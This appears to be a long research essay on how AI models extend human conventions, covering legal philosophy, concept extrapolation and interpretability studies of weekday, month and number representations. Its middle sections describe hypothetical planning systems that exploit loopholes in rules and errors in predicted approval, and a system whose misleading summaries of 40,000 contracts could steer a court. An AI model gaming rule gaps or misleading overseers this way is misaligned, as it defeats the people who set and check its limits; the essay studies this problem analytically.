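Lon Fuller replied with a case that seems to belong in the core. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it will be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words fixes its core. By that test the truck is as clear a case as any car, but few people would say the rule was meant to keep out war memorials.

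Until someone proposed the memorial, every vehicle that came to the park was also something people drove there. A learner that fits all the past cases can't tell from them whether being a vehicle or being driven in the park mattered. It would need to know why people wanted the rule, and even then two people who wanted it for different reasons might disagree about the truck.

### Mistakes, gaps and splits

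How to judge a model on a new case depends on how far people's practice settles that case. If the practice settles it and the model gets it wrong, the model has made a *mistake*. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, Armstrong gives the example of CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and agents learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents ignored it and kept running right. People who knew the game knew that the goal was still to reach the coin. Training with coins in different places could have corrected the agents.

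In other cases the practice doesn't settle the answer, and the model has reached a *gap*. When southern states began to leave the United States in 1860, the Constitution had no clause about secession. President Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to stop it. Lincoln claimed war powers to stop it. Each could extend the precedents to support his position. But some answers are unacceptable even in a gap. Both presidents would have thought the claim that states could secede only on Tuesdays as unreasonable as the woman's belief in quus.

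A *split* occurs when people agree about a case until they have to describe it in finer detail. Shapiro and Roberts quote Blackburn's example of the word "mother". The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, and normally she also brought it up. Once doctors could transfer embryos from one woman to another, the word no longer identified a single person. Under British law, the mother is the woman who carries the child. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California ruled for the woman who had supplied the egg and intended to raise the child.

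The two decisions are good evidence against classical realism, at least for this word. People in Britain and California had used "mother" in much the same way for generations, and neither the British Parliament nor the Californian court seems to have misunderstood it. A model that had learned this usage perfectly still could not have derived both answers from it. It would also have needed to predict something else, such as how much weight each legal system would give to the parents' intentions.

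One can often tell the three apart by explaining the case fully to several people who follow the convention. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model has made a mistake. If they don't know what to say, or disagree however much they learn, the convention has a gap. If they agree on the ordinary question, such as whether the child has a mother, but give different answers to the more exact one, there is a split.

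### Where to cut a rose

Splits can occur without new technology. In an online discussion of natural abstractions, someone asked where you can cut a rosebush and get a rose. A florist wants half a metre of stem, a gardener cuts just above a bud, and a cook who wants the petals snaps the flower off at its base. All of them have picked a rose. Cutting through the middle of the flower or sawing through the bush at soil level doesn't count. The acceptable cuts span perhaps 60 centimetres, and nobody has needed to be more exact.

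The reply was that a concept can be clear even when it is unclear whether a particular thing falls under it. Wentworth takes the same view of whales and the concept of fish. The questioner accepted this but also meant that different observers might consistently draw the boundary in different places, and that this would be fine.

The University of Leeds' *Kind concepts as idealised models* discusses the conventions people share about where a dog ends and when it dies, which work so well that we hardly notice them. But many of Socrates' cells would have carried on for hours or even days, so the moment of his death could be placed at many points in that period. The choice made little difference to the Athenians, but it became urgent when ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, because surgeons who wanted to transplant organs needed to know whether the patient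 was dead.

A model that can draw finer distinctions than people do will find them almost everywhere, but it can ignore most of them. If a florist's customers are happy with any stem between 40 and 60 centimetres, a system that cuts at 47 has not misunderstood them. Problems arise when something else depends on the exact length and the system chooses the length for that reason. Suppose it has to mail a thousand roses and pays postage by weight. It will cut the stems as short as it can while the flowers still count as roses, and the customers will receive them on one-centimetre stalks.

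### Why a search finds the gaps

The same thing happens with whole plans. A rule is worth having only where somebody would gain by breaking it. People have usually dealt with the obvious ways to get that gain, so a plan that still gets it without clearly breaking the rule must use a way they haven't considered. A search for the best plan tends to find such plans even if nobody designed it to look for loopholes.

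Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest way to get parcels from one side of Hart's park to the other without taking a vehicle into it. The firm's planning system generates plans at random and picks the fastest one that people wouldn't clearly call a violation. Of the possible plans, 99% are ordinary routes around the park, with times spread evenly between 30 and 60 minutes. The other 1% cross the park by means nobody has ruled on, such as a conveyor belt along the path or a sledge on a winch. Their times are spread evenly between 20 and 60 minutes, so only a quarter of them are faster than every ordinary route.

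A randomly drawn plan has a 0.01 × ¼ = 0.0025 chance of being one of these very fast ones. The chance that at least one of *n* plans is very fast is 1 − 0.9975ⁿ, and in that case the system will choose an unforeseen plan. The system can also choose an unforeseen plan that takes 30 minutes or more, but the chance of this is only about 0.75% for a single plan and shrinks as the system compares more plans. Adding the two chances gives the following results.

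| Plans the system compares | Chance that it chooses an unforeseen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

The system's understanding of the rule is the same in every row. A test on 100 randomly drawn plans would include about one of the unforeseen kind on average, and would have a 37% chance of including none. The system would therefore look almost perfect on the test, even though it will nearly always choose a plan that falls in a gap when it compares a thousand plans.

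We could tell the system why the park has the rule. If the council wanted quiet and safety, a clattering conveyor belt at ankle height is ruled out. But "quiet" and "safe" have gaps too, and the search will find those. It might propose a silent cable that carries parcels five metres above the grass. The cable would meet both aims, but the council may never have considered whether visitors are entitled to an open sky. If the system knows the rule's purpose, the remaining gaps may do less harm.

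This matters more when the system searches harder and when the unforeseen plans are much better than the others. A system that proposes the first reasonable plan it finds will rarely run into the problem. The numbers also depend on the assumption that the system treats a plan as permitted when the practice doesn't address it. Several proposals describe what it could do instead.

Two cases can help test them. In one, an AI system rearranges a company's affairs through 40,000 contracts, and no accountant can work out whether the company still owns its mine. In the other, a hospital scans a dying man's brain and starts a simulation that talks as he did and remembers his wedding, and his wife asks whether she is a widow. People can't follow what happened in the first case, while in the second they can follow it, at least in outline, but still don't know how to answer her.

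### Leaving the decision to people's own procedures

Shapiro and Roberts list several ways communities can extend their conventions. People can decide the new case one way or the other, let a word acquire two meanings, or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". Courts, councils and public consultations make some of these choices formally. A model might therefore not need to know in advance whether a rolling ball is a vehicle, provided it has learned who decides such things and how.

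The procedures for deciding new cases are conventions too, and people have written a great deal about them. English courts, for example, decide whether something is a motor vehicle partly by asking whether a reasonable person would say that general use on the roads was one of its uses. A court used this test in 1963 to exclude a go-kart, and a later court used it to include the Go-Ped, a small motorised scooter. A model that had learned the test could have made a decent guess about both rulings.

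Predicting the council's decision is a poor replacement for a hearing, though. If the courier firm applies for permission to install a conveyor belt, people who walk in the park can object, and the council can attach conditions or change its mind after a month. None of this happens if the system only predicts that the council would agree. A search over many plans can also exploit errors in these predictions, just as it can exploit the rule. Among a thousand plans, some will get a high predicted chance of approval only because the prediction is wrong, and a system that selects for approval and speed will tend to pick them.

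Procedures for settling disputes can also have gaps. In 1860 Americans disagreed about secession and about who had the authority to settle it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state could not leave on its own, but the Civil War had decided the matter four years earlier.

A court could settle the widow's case more reliably than the mine's. If a court or parliament with the right authority decides that she is a widow, then in law she is one, and nobody has to discover a hidden fact about marriage. The law on who owns a mine may be clear, but the court can't apply it without understanding the contracts. It would probably have to rely on a summary, perhaps from the same system that wrote the contracts. If the summary is misleading, the court will reach the verdict that people *would* believe, which is the problem Christiano and colleagues describe for the diamond in the vault.

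### Staying near the clear cases

A more cautious system could avoid gaps by choosing only plans that resemble what people have already accepted. The courier firm's system would send its parcels around the park and lose at most ten minutes per delivery. For many tasks, this would be a minor loss.

The system needs some way to measure resemblance, which raises the problem of Kripke's sceptic again. Most people would say that 68 + 57 is very like the sums you have done before, but by the quus standard it is across a boundary from them. People's answers can help the system, because a question on which they change their answers as often as McCloskey and Glucksberg's subjects did about olives is probably not a clear case. But this won't reveal gaps that nobody has noticed. For those, the system has to rely on its own measure of what is unusual.

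Caution might well have kept the company out of trouble, since no one has ever accepted a scheme of 40,000 contracts that no accountant can understand. But each contract could be an ordinary lease or sale, of a kind courts have enforced for centuries. A system that checks the contracts one at a time will find only clear cases, so it has to compare the whole scheme with what people have done before.

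No earlier case is close enough to the widow's to follow. If she wants to remarry, the registrar must either let her or turn her away, and both choices extend the convention. Refusing to act also decides her case. This problem will become more common if technology changes daily life quickly, because fewer of the situations people and machines face will resemble the old ones.

### Generating several extensions and asking

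Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, starts from the expectation that a system's concepts will shift when the world, or the system's picture of it, changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this *model splintering*. It defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from one context and extend it safely to a more general one. The paper argues that model splintering makes this ability necessary, and that AI alignment is impossible without it.

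In one of Armstrong's examples, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It could be learning to recognise either the faces or the words. When it later meets a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should detect that the two features no longer match, produce a classifier for each and find out which one people meant. Armstrong told AXRP that unlabelled data can show which features to separate. An image of one handwritten zero above another has hundreds of features, including every curve of each digit. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, or the reverse, it learns that the useful distinction is between the top digit and the bottom one.

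A concept can sometimes be extended in more than one way. Temperature has at least two extensions, a quantity in physics and the way warmth feels to us. Armstrong thinks the moral idea that "all men are created equal" was successfully extended to votes for women, although this contradicts what the people who wrote the phrase intended. He doesn't think any theory guarantees that such extensions will succeed, or that they must fail.

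Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised an objection to Armstrong that is much like quus. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so today's situation is always new in at least that respect. A system could extend any goal in the normal way or reverse it when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong accepted that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but he would ignore sudden reversals unless something in people's behaviour hinted at them. This is sensible advice for building a system, but it assumes that we can recognise which changes are relevant, and Armstrong acknowledged that we use human judgement for this.

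If asking is impractical, the system could choose a plan that does reasonably well on all the candidates. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of a plan's scores on each candidate, which ranks plans by the product of their scores. Suppose a system trained on videos of happy people can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of them. A plan that scores 1 for people and 99 for videos has a product of 99, while one that scores 50 for each has a product of 2,500, so the system chooses the second. Armstrong calls this kind of combination a placeholder for a better method and concedes that it doesn't work when the candidates are directly opposed.

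His approach would help with part of the mine problem. The system could ask whether "own" means holding the legal title or controlling the mine and receiving its profits. The company's directors can answer this without reading any of the contracts. Someone still has to establish who controls the mine under the 40,000 contracts, and asking the directors won't reveal that.

In the widow's case, the system can easily state two ways to extend the convention: a marriage ends when the husband's body dies, or it lasts as long as someone with his memories exists. But the people it asks have no settled opinion to report. They will form one as they answer, and it may depend on how the system presents the question. Armstrong observes that telling a story in the right way can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair.

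The system also can't choose a status between wife and widow, because the registrar's form has no box for one. People might eventually create a new status for her, with some of a widow's rights and some of a wife's. They are less likely to think of it if the system offers them only the two extensions it has generated.

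## Whether different models represent the same conventions alike

Everyone who uses a calendar agrees that Tuesday comes after Monday, while the case of the widow has no settled answer. If models represented even the days of the week differently, there would be little reason to expect them to represent marriage or the limits of a task alike.

A language model turns each word into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which each layer then revises. Researchers can compare these lists across words and models, and can alter them to see how the model's answer changes. They have done this for weekdays, months and numerals. The evidence below on social norms comes from models' answers instead.

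### Seven points on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that take more than one number to describe. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. They grouped entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activity from one group at a time and plotted the result. In one GPT-2 group, the points for the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order. In another, the points for the months formed a circle, and Mistral 7B had both circles too.

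A model can have such a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of starting day and number of days from one to seven. GPT-2 got 8 right, one more than it would have by always naming the same day. Mistral got 31, and another model, Llama 3 8B, got 29. On 144 similar prompts about months, GPT-2 got 10 right, Mistral 125 and Llama 143.

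Engels and colleagues then tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles. For the prompt about two days from Monday, they moved the model's internal state for "Monday" to Thursday's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that state with its average over all the prompts, to remove any other trace of Monday. A model that uses the circle should then lean towards Saturday instead of Wednesday. In the early layers, this change had almost as much effect as copying in the whole state from a prompt about Thursday. The place on the circle therefore carries nearly all the information these models use about which day is in the question.

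No physical process outside human society repeats every seven days, so when a model represents the days of the week as a loop of seven points, that loop can only come from what people do and write. The months are a less clear case because they divide the year, which is an astronomical cycle.

### How a model gets from Monday to Wednesday

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model above, answers these questions by adding numbers. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. A model with a circle of days could instead answer by rotating the circle.

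The main evidence comes from *patching*, copying part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another. With the relevant activity from "6+8=" copied into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. With the activity from the question about August copied into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons in one layer. The neurons that matter most for weekdays and months all belong to the group that the model uses for ordinary addition. A circle for the answer appears only several layers later.

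These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. The model uses the position on the circle to identify the month in the question, then counts in decimal and converts the total back to a month, as many people do. But two models could have identical circles and calculate differently, and Feucht and colleagues warn that the mechanism they found may not exist in other models.

Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" sits slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's circle of days, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously, with Monday evening at its own point. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral and a larger version of GPT-2.

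Their most detailed results are for Llama. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the point about as far as clock times did. The researchers then took prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the model's state for the day halfway to that of the next day. The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that does represent the time of day changed the prediction by one to two hours.

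When they also moved the model's state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, its later activity hardly changed near a day but changed quickly between days. They took nearly 50,000 snippets of web text that ended in the name of a day and swapped in each of the other days. The surrounding words shifted all seven points together and left them in seven separate clusters. Even the point for a sentence that hedged between Monday and Tuesday mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

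These models appear to represent seven distinct days in a fixed order, as people do. People treat each day as a single unit, so rent due on Monday is due that day whether it is one in the morning or eleven at night. The models don't seem to represent this convention in finer detail than people use. Some of the effect may come from each day having its own name. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names of the days from the model's possible outputs, the seven-step pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

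### Why text produces circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle that models form for the months to how often words appear near each other, so a model doesn't need a theory of calendars to form it. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January appears with February about as often as June does with July.

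A made-up example with weekdays shows why this produces a circle. Suppose we score how strongly two days go together in text, with 1 for a day and itself, ½ for neighbouring days, ¼ for days two apart and ⅛ for days three apart. If we write the scores in a 7 by 7 table and move every day along by one, the table stays the same. The main patterns in any table like this are waves that go around the week a whole number of times. The strength of the wave that goes around *k* times is

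1 + 2 × [½ cos(2π*k*/7) + ¼ cos(4π*k*/7) + ⅛ cos(6π*k*/7)],

which comes to 1.29 for *k* = 1, 0.48 for *k* = 2 and 0.36 for *k* = 3. Each wave has a cosine part and a sine part. The slowest one places day number *d* at the point (cos 2π*d*/7, sin 2π*d*/7), and these seven points lie evenly around a circle. This wave accounts for about 61% of the variation between the days, so a learner that keeps only the strongest patterns will keep the circle.

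Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for *word embeddings*, simple models that learn a list of numbers for each word using only the words that occur near it. One of these, word2vec, arranges the months in a circle when trained on Wikipedia. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. For example, musicians can shift every chord in a piece up by the same interval, or turn major chords into minor ones in a regular way. If the statistics of chords stay the same under these changes, a model that learns from them will arrange the chords in the circle of fifths, a diagram that music students learn.

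Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about how often months appear with each other, and the embeddings still had the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May", which has another meaning.) The order came from seasonal words such as "ski", which appears more often with December, and "beach", which appears more often with August. A handful of such words is enough to reconstruct that order, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, are not.

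In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the time of year is highly redundant, since many sets of words reveal it. The circle of months is therefore partly evidence about a natural cycle. A learner that had only weather records could find a cycle of one year, but not where July ends and August begins. The week may well be redundant too, because words like "church", "payday" and "hangover" probably appear more often with certain days. But people also create those patterns, so a learner that had only data about nature could not reconstruct the week.

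### Counting in tens

Sums come out the same in any base, so a concept of number that came from arithmetic alone should not favor base ten. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that language models' representations of numbers do favor it, repeating every 2, 5 and 10.

A model's internal state for a number is a list of values, some of which rise and fall as the number increases. A *Fourier transform* measures how much of this movement repeats with each possible period. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) applied the method to GPT-J's internal states for the numbers from 0 to 360 and found clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10.

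They then proposed that the model represents a number *a* by combining the values

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix because the points go round in circles while moving steadily along a line. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at the same place on the circle with period 10 but at different distances along the line. They included the period of 100 partly because they already knew that people count in base ten, so that period is weaker evidence than the other three.

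They tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with one number changed, such as 58 + 31 instead of 23 + 31. They then replaced the model's state for the changed number and measured how far its output shifted back towards the original answer. Using the true state for the original number scored 8.34 on their scale, a state rebuilt from the helix scored 7.21, and one rebuilt from an ordinary polynomial with as many terms scored 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B also represent numbers this way.

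*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) directly compared models from different families. The models' representations of numbers were more alike than their representations of randomly chosen pieces of words, and the 63 strongest frequencies in the number representations were the same in every model.

Some of this agreement can arise from how often people write each number. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including simple word embeddings. It also found them in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text. The count has these peaks because people write numbers like 20 and 50 more often than numbers like 19 and 53.

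Fu and colleagues therefore used a harder test. They trained a simple classifier to identify a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) from each system's representations. The systems in the next table all learned from the same collection of web text. The percentages are ordinary accuracy, converted from Fu and colleagues' scores, which correct for guessing.

| System | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | How often the classifier gets the last digit right |
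|---|---|---|
| Transformer (the design behind most current language models) | Yes | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer design that reads text in sequence) | Yes | 80% |
| word2vec | Yes | 36% |
| LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence) | Yes | About 10%, the same as guessing |
| Count of how often each number occurs | Yes | About 10% |

The LSTM had an even stronger peak at 10 than the transformer. Its representations of numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4 have different averages, but each group is so spread out that the two overlap. Fu and colleagues prove that the classifier needs a peak to work, but that a peak of any size can still be insufficient.

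The representation also depended on choices unrelated to numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer with a different optimiser, accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. When they gave the LSTM shortcut connections between its layers, which most modern designs have, it began to separate the digits too.

These results illustrate that models can represent the same convention in different ways. Nearly any system trained on text containing numbers picks up some trace of base ten, but whether it separates numbers cleanly by last digit depends on how it is built. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about information, so it doesn't guarantee that a simple classifier can recover the convention from every model.

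### Arithmetic without decimal text

Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition problems to find out whether the preference for ten comes from people's writing or from arithmetic. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the model read and wrote them in blocks of three. To get the last block of 4,731 + 2,642, it has to add 731 and 642 and drop the thousand, which leaves 373. The model does this kind of calculation for every block, and the prime factors of 1,000 are 2 and 5. In all the runs, the model learned to sort numbers almost perfectly by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

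In another version, no number went above 999 and the model received each one as a single symbol, so nothing in the symbols showed that 473 and 483 have the same last digit. The internal patterns in these runs varied with the optimisation method and the random starting point, and none sorted numbers by last digit.

This result is odd if you expect nature to produce more agreement than convention does. Addition is one of the best candidates for a natural abstraction, yet the learners agreed on a representation only when they had access to people's notation. The result is tentative because each method had only two random starts, and the small version had only about 500,000 different sums to learn from. At least one of the small version's runs never learned to add numbers it hadn't been trained on.

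A further experiment changed the notation. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums written in base ten, base fifteen or base sixteen.

| Base of the written sums | Remainders that the model sorts cleanly |
|---|---|
| Ten | After division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| Fifteen | After division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| Sixteen | None of those tested |

In base ten, a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine its last digit. If the remainders are 1 and 3, for example, the digit must be 3. In base fifteen, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine the last digit. Sixteen can't be split into different primes in this way, since its only prime factor is 2, and the models' peaks in that base were at arbitrary places.

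Very few communities have ever counted in base fifteen, but the models trained on it still settled on periods that suit it. This supports the optimist's claim that the particular convention is an accident, while the way learners respond to it is fairly regular. Base sixteen shows that this regularity has limits, because a convention can be perfectly consistent and easy to state without giving different learners an obvious way to organise it.

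### Guessing what people will find appropriate

Questions about manners mostly lack the exact answers that questions about days and digits have. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 scenarios pairing 37 behaviours with 15 places, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus, singing in a lift and reading in church. There were, coincidentally, also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

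Strimling and colleagues then asked language models to estimate the average American rating for each scenario. They measured how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the true averages.

| Model | Share of participants who were further from the average than the model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% |

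The comparison favours the models, as Strimling and colleagues partly acknowledge. The models had to guess the average, while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knows that most people dislike whistling on buses, but doesn't mind it herself, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, so each rating is a sort of estimate of the average.

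A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. If people's ratings of a scenario typically have a standard deviation of 2 points, a participant's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average on a typical scenario. Over 50 scenarios, luck would mostly even out, and hardly anyone's average error would be below 1 point. A model that was off by 1 point each time would probably beat all 555 people, including many who could have guessed the averages better than the model did if asked.

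The experiment is still good evidence that these models can predict American manners accurately. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings across scenarios, and the other three models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91%. This success is consistent with the third view, on which models learn how people judge, since the models were asked to predict people's judgements. For manners, the gap between how people judge and what their rule requires is also small, because no authority comparable to a registrar or central bank could overrule nearly all Americans if they continued to think it's fine to read in church.

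The errors tell us more about whether models are alike. These were some of the largest for GPT-4.5:

| Scenario | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Kissing at the movies | 7.41 | 4.57 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

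Some of these differences may come from different readings of the same words. Someone reading in church could have a Bible or a thriller, and someone running at a football game could be a player or a spectator on the pitch. A model also has little direct evidence about whether you may wave to a friend in your own bedroom, because people have little reason to write about it.

Strimling and colleagues report that the errors of all the models were correlated, so the models tended to go wrong on the same scenarios and in the same direction. Agreement among several models about a norm is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their errors were independent. If four models made unrelated errors of the same typical size, averaging their estimates would halve the error. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, averaging would reduce it by only about 8%. When one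 model misjudges a borderline case, three others asked to check it could make the same mistake.

### The same text behind every model

If the models learned these conventions from the same sources, their errors should be correlated. The models in the weekday and numeral experiments learned mostly from large collections of web text, which overlap a good deal. Fu and colleagues attribute the similarity in how models represent numbers to shared data and a shared way of splitting text into tokens. They compare it to the similarity between the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately under similar pressures.

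They also tested how much the data matter by replacing the numbers in each passage with numbers from a different passage. The accuracy of the classifier for last digits dropped from 87% to 36%. When they drew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, it dropped to chance. The model had learned to sort numbers largely from what people use them for, so a model trained on different text could sort them differently.

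The agreement between models is therefore solid evidence for one part of the optimistic view, that learners with quite different designs recover conventions like the week and base ten from human text. It is much weaker evidence about learners with other data, and almost no evidence about learners with other aims. Nearly all of these models learned mainly by predicting people's words, and the week is useful to all of them for that task. A system that had learned only to fold proteins would be a fairer test of whether a learner needs weekdays, and nobody would expect it to represent the seven days as a circle.

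A less extreme test would compare models trained on different languages. The Portuguese name for Monday means roughly "second", and the Mandarin name means "week one". If a model converts days to numbers before it adds, as Llama-3.1-8B does, a Portuguese model might count Monday as 2 and a Mandarin one might count it as 1. Adding two days would give 4 and 3, and both models would correctly answer Wednesday. Their representations would differ only in how they label the same days, which the theorem about natural latents allows.

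Months would be slightly harder to match, because the seasons help to relate months to one another and fall at different times in different countries. Australian writing associates the beach with December, so a model trained on it should have the usual circle of months, but with the words for summer on the opposite side from where a British model has them.

Manners probably vary much more. Strimling and colleagues studied only American norms, and their prompt told the models whose ratings to estimate. The models' scores don't show whether they could predict what people in Senegal think of kissing in a cinema, or whether a model trained mostly on Japanese text would make the same mistakes. Differences of either kind wouldn't refute the optimist, because a convention can be a natural abstraction in one country and irrelevant in another.

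The claim that human conventions become natural abstractions would be damaged more if two models learned from the people of the same town and predicted them equally well, but represented their conventions so differently that nobody could translate between the models. The theorem rules this out for conventions that are visible in every large sample of the town's behaviour, such as the days the banks close, but not for looser ones, such as how late a dinner guest may arrive.

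## How models handle conventions that are changed, disputed or new

A convention could have been different, so someone who understands it as a convention should be able to follow another one when asked. British drivers keep right in France, but many of them look the wrong way at the first junction, because keeping left is partly a rule they know holds only in some countries and partly a habit. The preference for ten that researchers have found inside language models could be either kind, and one way to find out is to ask a model to count in another base.

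### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared language models' scores on 11 tasks under the usual and the changed rules. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes straight after 8. To add 27 and 62, you add 7 and 2 to make nine, write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so the answer is 100, where base ten would give 89.

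They also asked the model which number comes after a given one, to check whether it had understood the new base. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right. For the sums, they prompted it to think step by step.

| Base | Which number comes next | Sums, no worked examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
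| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually say which number comes next in base nine, but without examples it got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but rarer. A model with one general rule for every base would have no reason to do better in the common ones. But a single worked example raised GPT-4's score in base eight from 60% to 97%, which suggests that it knew the rule but tended to slip back into base ten.

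Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than habit. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base nine are slightly longer on average and that base eleven needs an extra digit. They didn't test people, but they expect people could adapt given enough time.

Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for chess. GPT-4 had to judge whether the first four moves of a game were legal, which they were in half the games. It got 87.8% right with the usual starting position. When the knights and bishops swapped places, it got 53.6% right, little better than guessing, although it always correctly said where those pieces now started. The programming task had a similar result. Python counts the items in a list from zero, while some other languages count from one. GPT-4 correctly worked out what 73.5% of the test programs would do in Python, but 24.8% in an invented language that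 differed from Python only in counting from one.

### What has changed since GPT-4

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on 2026 models, but several studies test parts of the same ability. Since 2023, many models have started to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them apply an unfamiliar rule one step at a time.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives the same kind of addition problem to small models of this type. In one example, a model has to add 66 and 50 in base seven. It adds 6 and 5 to get 11, divides by 7 to get 1 with 4 left over, and answers 146. It also converts both numbers to base ten (48 and 35) and confirms that their sum, 83, is 146 in base seven. The model evidently has a rule that works for other bases, but it does much of the arithmetic in base ten, as Llama-3.1-8B does with months.

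Two models can get the same score on the first attempt even if one fails at random and the other always fails on the same problems. Suppose one model has an even chance of getting each sum right, and another always gets the same half right. Both score about 50% on the first attempt, but after 32 attempts the first will have solved nearly every sum at least once, while the second will still have solved only half. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem in base seven and base ten. They found that similar scores on the first attempt could become very different after many attempts. We can't tell from GPT-4's 38.6% in base nine whether it failed at random or always on the same problems.

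Changing the base only requires a model to apply a different setting. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates such problems from ones where the model first has to work out something hidden. Suppose a sales tax falls from 20% to 10%. A jacket that costs £50 before tax now costs £55 with tax. If you only know that someone paid £60 for it under the old tax, you first have to work back to £50. On maths word problems, GPT-4o got 93.1% right when it only had to apply the new setting and 68.6% when it had to work backwards. Llama-3.3-70B got 95.1% and 82.2%. People often have to work backwards when a law changes, because the old law has already affected the facts they have.

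### Familiar symbols with new meanings

In these problems the model changes one setting and does a short calculation. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 11 leading models on whole programs written in a small version of the C language, and gave each model a full set of rules for running them. In one condition, the plus and minus signs swapped meanings, as did "less than" and "greater than". In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual ones, so the models had no old meaning to rely on.

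Under the normal rules, the best models correctly predicted up to 90% of the programs' final results. With altered rules and more complex programs, scores fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the models had to write out every step of a program and the rule that justified it, most never got a whole program right, and the best got 35% of them right. A typical program in the harder sets takes about 180 steps, so a model that reverts to the old meaning once in 100 steps will usually get at least one step wrong.

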